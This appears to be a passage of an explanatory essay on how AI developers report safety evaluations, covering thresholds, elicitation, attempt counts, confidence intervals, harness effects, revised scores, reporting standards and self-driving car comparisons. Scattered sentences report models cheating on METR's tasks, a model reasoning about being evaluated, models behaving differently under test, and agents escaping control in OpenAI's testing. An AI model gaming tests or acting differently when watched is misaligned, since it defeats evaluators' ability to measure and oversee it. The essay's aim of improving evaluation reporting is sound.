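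The LessWrong post accepts this risk and proposes that critics pair each criticism with a question to less open developers. If a company reveals a training mistake and gives a poor excuse, critics should say so. They should then point out that a named competitor has not revealed whether it made the same mistake, that its model may therefore be more dangerous, and that it should answer. Critics should also praise good cards and the good parts of bad ones.

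This is a sensible remedy because unravelling requires a reader who notices silence and treats it as bad news, and the remedy is meant to provide one. The request is also specific. A company can easily ignore a complaint that it should be more transparent, but if four of five developers say whether they made a particular mistake, the fifth has a harder time explaining why it won't.

Questions from specialists could fail to influence developers that don't care what specialists think. xAI faced public criticism over Grok 4 and later stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's questions. For a company like that, the questions have to come from someone it can't ignore, such as a large customer or an attorney general. Critics may also be too lenient with developers that disclose more. A critic who follows every objection to Anthropic with a worse suspicion about xAI may leave readers thinking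 that Anthropic's mistake was minor, when it might be serious enough to delay a release.

A poor card can also be worse than none. If a developer overrates its safeguards in a card, customers who believe it may take risks they would have avoided if they had known nothing. The claim that a poor card is better than none is safer to use when deciding how harshly to treat companies than when deciding how much to trust their documents.

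Rival developers could ask these questions better than most critics, because they know which mistakes are easy to make in training and which records would reveal them. They would also have to answer the same questions.

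## How the design of a report helps or hinders checking

A developer could answer most of these questions in the system card, and the more fully it does so, the less a check costs. In an earlier example, a researcher expected to gain $10,000 from a check that cost $50,000, so she did something else. Much of that $50,000 would go on working out what the developer already knows, such as which version of the model it tested and how many attempts it allowed. If the card gave these details and so reduced the cost to $8,000, she would do the check. She would also have a better chance of proving an error, because the developer couldn't easily reply that she had used the wrong method.

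### Thresholds and human baselines

Readers can treat a score as evidence of safety only if they know what score would have indicated danger. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* showed that developers usually left this score out in 2025. For example, OpenAI argued that its models were not dangerous hackers partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research model solved 70% of those challenges without using the internet, but OpenAI did not state what percentage would have been sufficient.

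Anthropic gave no score for one group of hacking tests, so outsiders had no number to dispute. It reported that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not have dangerous hacking abilities, and it may have been right.

Human scores help readers judge what a model's score means. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the comparison is inexact because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.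 A model that matches specialists needs more explanation than one that is somewhat better than its predecessor. Google may have had a good explanation, but readers who saw only its chart had little reason to ask for one.

Human baselines can also be weak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ranks hacking tasks by how long an expert would need to complete them. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. Because AISI discloses this, critics know which figures to question.

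### How hard the testers tried

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not bring out its full ability. For instance, the score on Google DeepMind's AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once the company counted several attempts at each task.

Allowing a model more attempts at a task can raise its score a lot, even if the model has not improved. Suppose a model completes a task in 15% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. Google's score may not be a simple success rate, and it may be based on a different number of attempts.

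The right number of attempts depends on the task. A programmer can run eight attempts overnight and keep the one that works, so a score based on the best of several attempts is probably a better guide to how much a model could speed up AI research. Someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks to find out whether one set of instructions works. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because it reasoned that developers could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate quite easily. By 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks. If a report gives the success rate for each task and the number of attempts, readers can recalculate the score for whichever use worries them.

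The tools a model is given affect its score as much as the number of attempts it gets. Meta inferred from low scores on its own hacking tests that its models were not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's evidence did not support that conclusion. Outsiders found the mistake because they could run the same tests, which would have been impossible with a private test described in one paragraph.

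Test settings that stay the same over time may not draw out a model's full ability. AISI limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time, and it warns that this understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. A report can give one result under fixed settings, for comparison, and another under the most generous settings, for judging danger.

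### Three runs in ten

AISI also runs "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished it in 6 of 10.

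If AISI had reported only percentages, readers would have seen 30% and then 60%, and might have concluded that the model had become twice as good. Ten runs are too few to show that. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For x successes in n runs, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

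For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The table also shows how much narrower the intervals would have been if AISI had got the same percentages from 100 runs.

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (earlier version) | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 (newer version) | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 22% to 40% |
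| 60 of 100 (hypothetical) | 60% | 50% to 69% |

With ten runs each, the two intervals overlap a great deal. If the versions were equally good and nine of the 20 runs would succeed whichever version made them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. With 100 runs each, a gap from 30% to 60% would be very hard to attribute to chance.

The newer version is probably better, but the stronger evidence for this is that it also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had finished that network before. A reader who saw only "30%" and "60%" would have thought them conclusive and had no reason to look for this evidence.

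Percentages alone would also not have shown readers that the version had changed. Both results are listed under the name Claude Mythos Preview, so an outsider who tested the newer checkpoint and got 60% could have accused AISI of an error in its first report. A checker needs to know which checkpoint the evaluator used.

Ten runs are enough for some purposes. Even if the earlier version's true success rate were only 11%, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Three successes show that the model can complete the attack, which may be all that a decision about safeguards requires. They do not show that it could attack a real company, because AISI gave the model access to the network, had nobody defending the network and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms.

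### One model, several headline scores

METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon use the same data and differ only in how they treat cheating. The lowest, 11.3 hours, follows METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure and has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. The 71-hour estimate leaves out the cheating attempts. Its interval is much wider, from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), because METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate, more than 270 hours, is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

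A developer could quote 270 hours to impress customers or 11 hours to reassure a regulator. METR published all three figures, defined cheating and gave examples of it, so readers can see how much the result depends on the scoring rule. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so someone who repeats the test with different prompts could get a fourth figure.

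The harness had a similar effect on GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) at each level of reasoning effort.

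| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made far more difference than the reasoning effort. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels, because each is the best result in its column. OpenAI quoted an ARC Prize staff member saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, a figure that also comes from the Provider Adapter.

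Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with a different harness, called Standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did the same. A fair comparison uses Astra's score with the Standard harness, 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Reporters could correct the mistake because ARC Prize had published the whole table on launch day. ARC Prize now plans to report scores from both harnesses for every model and label them clearly.

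The Standard harness is the better guide for a buyer comparing models, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, because an attacker can use the best software available. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed every level with Nvidia's harness. A low score with a simple harness is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Developers have the opposite incentive. A note on OpenAI's launch page described its scores as "the maximum at any effort", whereas a year earlier OpenAI had allowed its models one attempt at AI research tasks meant to detect danger. There may be good reasons for each choice, but a developer that looks for its model's best performance when selling it should look just as hard when testing whether it is dangerous.

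### Figures that change after publication

Even a checker who knows all the settings needs the published figures to stay the same, or a record of how they changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra. The model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% about three hours later and 4.2% again the next day. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a hard mathematics test changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

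OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some changes helped its competitor Anthropic, two of whose models gained on a medical test. One change also has a fairly innocent explanation. OpenAI listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% on the final page. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort, so OpenAI had probably just switched to the highest of the six scores.

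A reader who arrived the next day would have seen one set of numbers and no sign of earlier ones. The late changes did not surprise Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which builds benchmarks, but he wants developers to explain what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. Developers already list dated corrections in some system cards and could easily do the same on launch pages.

### A checklist for biological and chemical tests

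Researchers have proposed several standards for what a report should contain. The most detailed one for dangerous capabilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). They work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and Stanford, and consulted 23 experts from government, campaign groups, universities and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test, since some are only for human graders and others only for automatic ones. Some criteria cover the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. Others cover the developer's reasoning, so a report should also state what result would have led to a different conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. Outsiders can rarely see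 the last two, but these may be more useful than a more precise score for recognizing a rushed decision.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and all three researchers then settled disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

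The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. The best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each developer could have improved its report by copying the others. No report included an example question, described elicitation in full or stated specifically what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The last two omissions match Stein-Perlman's complaints.

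A small detail in how a test is run can change the result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was not concealing anything. But a reader needed to know that the easier version might no longer distinguish between strong models.

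For its report, Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether these questions require a model to recall facts or to plan. Publishing one example question with the pathogen's name removed would have made this much clearer and revealed very little of the test.

### Who tested the model, and on what terms

STREAM focuses on the test itself. Readers also need to know who the testers were, who chose and paid them, and what they could see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover six topics: the auditors' identity, the scope, the method, access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any independent review.

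Researchers scored 20 reports published between October 2023 and February 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for scope and 1.15 for method, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were selected and paid. Twelve of the 20 mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. Reports from government and nonprofit evaluators all scored 0 on integrity, no better than developers' reports.

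The scores measure how openly an evaluator describes its work rather than how good the work is. A report can get full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed its findings and explaining why. This makes sense, because readers can allow for a weakness they know about. METR's 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's right of approval, then lists everything OpenAI provided. It would probably have scored much higher than METR's earlier reports. Describing the terms doesn't remove the restrictions on what evaluators may publish.

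### What published results leave out

To compare many models, a checker needs machine-readable data. But the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places, and one benchmark's name may cover several tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches up such names and collects published results in one database, which covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

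In the database, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the limit on the length of the model's answers. Tests of agents depend heavily on how long a model may work and with what tools, but the entries for these tests never included the plan and limits of the evaluation. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none.

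These figures may exaggerate the problem. The database takes its results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, so it may be missing settings that a developer explained deep inside a system card. But results are still harder to check when their settings are that hard to find.

The database also shows that tests are rarely repeated, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. More than one organisation had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Reuel and colleagues apply the same 5% threshold to every test and ignore random variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance, as a gap between 3 and 6 successes in 10 could be. Nobody can tell which ones are, because the settings are missing.

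Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined claims instead of scores. It rated the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on the website Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% had no support, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

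An unsupported claim may still be true. The percentages also may not apply to a long system card from Anthropic or OpenAI, because most of the documents were Hugging Face cards, which developers of all sizes write for models that anyone can download. The study is better evidence that safety claims are harder to verify than other claims in the same kind of document. Safety claims are also the ones that customers and rivals have least reason to check.

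### Whether reports improved in 2026

Nobody seems to have scored the 2026 system cards with STREAM, so the evidence of improvement is patchy. In late 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Some newer cards include details that earlier ones left out. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, for example, gives a human baseline for the virology test and reports the effect of a software change. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and scheming in its July 2026 scorecard.

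Thresholds have improved less. The Future of Life Institute also asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for instance, depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts, which no score can establish. Some basic details are also missing. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the GPT-6 Astra system card has "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test and does not give the number of questions. Both helped write *Evaluation Cards*, so they have an interest in better reporting, but anyone can confirm that the number is missing.

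On balance, the largest developers now publish more results and explain more of their methods than in 2025. They are still reluctant to state in advance what result would change their minds, which is the information a critic of a release decision needs most.

### How self-driving car companies report safety

Developers of self-driving cars have faced the same problems for longer, though crashes are easier to count than dangerous capabilities. For years, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report disengagements, the times when the system switched off or a human driver took over. Journalists used the figures to rank companies by miles between disengagements.

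Waymo and Cruise, both leading companies, objected that this was a poor measure of safety. The number depends on whether a company tests on quiet or busy roads and on which interventions it counts. It also makes a company look worse if its drivers take over at the first sign of trouble. The companies had an interest in making this objection, but they were right. A compulsory figure in a common format can still mislead if companies produce it under different conditions.

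For years, Tesla compared the miles between crashes for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with the average for all cars in the United States. Critics pointed out that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone. Suppose Autopilot and human drivers both have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads. If Autopilot does 90% of its driving on motorways and humans do 40%, Autopilot will average 1.3 crashes per million miles and humans 2.8. Autopilot would then look more than twice as safe despite being no safer on either kind of road. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and driver age and found the apparent advantage largely disappeared.

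Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates and publishes data for download. Critics can change an assumption and recalculate the result, which was much harder with Tesla's summary figures. Federal rules also require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, which gives outsiders a second source for the count. Researchers can still dispute the human baseline, because many minor crashes aren't reported to the police and the baseline depends on an estimate of how many. Waymo's own staff wrote much of the research, and deaths are too rare for a firm comparison without a very large number of miles.

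AI developers rarely publish incident rates. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Without the number of runs or hours of work, nobody can compare this with another developer's figure or tell whether the problem is getting worse. A developer that reported 20 incidents would have about a quarter of OpenAI's rate if it had run as many tests, but about two and a half times OpenAI's rate if it had run a tenth as many.

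### The costs of a more detailed report

Some details would help an attacker, such as a full description of how testers got a model to assist with a biological weapon. STREAM lets a developer leave out such details if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. This is better than an unexplained gap because readers know what kind of information is missing and who has seen it. They still have to trust the third party, which may depend on the developer for access.

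Commercial secrets are harder to deal with because a developer's best prompts and tools may be valuable to competitors, and only the developer knows how valuable. Third-party statements would work here too. A company could call almost anything embarrassing a trade secret, but an evaluator with access to the full text can judge whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR did for one of Anthropic's reports.

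Disclosure can also make a test easier to cheat on. If a developer publishes all the questions, later models may learn the answers in training. A published threshold can become a target, and when xAI reported a score of 49% on a test with a 50% limit, outsiders wondered whether the model or the preparation had improved. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars. AI models can behave differently during a test even if nobody tells them to, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation. Evaluators can reduce these risks by publishing the method and one example, keeping the other questions private and replacing them regularly.

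Precise statements are also riskier for the developer. A company that names 50% as its threshold and then scores 51% has to act or explain itself, and in California it may have to explain itself to the attorney general. Lawyers may therefore prefer vague wording such as "sufficiently succeed". Standards help because a developer that follows one takes on no more risk than competitors that follow it too.

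These reports also take work to produce, and developers often write them just before a launch. A card with ten biological tests could need about 200 answers to satisfy STREAM, and other standards would require some of the same information in a different form. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so their own system extracts what it can automatically. Developers can also save effort by using one report for several purposes. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for reports on the risks of using models internally, designed to satisfy three sets of rules.

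More detail also makes reports longer, and few people already finish a 210-page card. Officials told Reuel and colleagues that they have little time to piece together technical results. *Evaluation Cards* therefore has a plain-language summary view and a research view with the settings, both drawn from the same record. People who tried it liked it, but the researchers have not yet systematically tested whether it improves users' judgements. A summary can also hide an important weakness, so each claim in it needs a link to the supporting evidence.

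A report could give much of what a checker needs in one line per test. The line for AISI's later result could read: "newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, 6 completed, about 20 hours for a person, no active defenders." A developer would also have to say how many completed runs would have made it delay the release.
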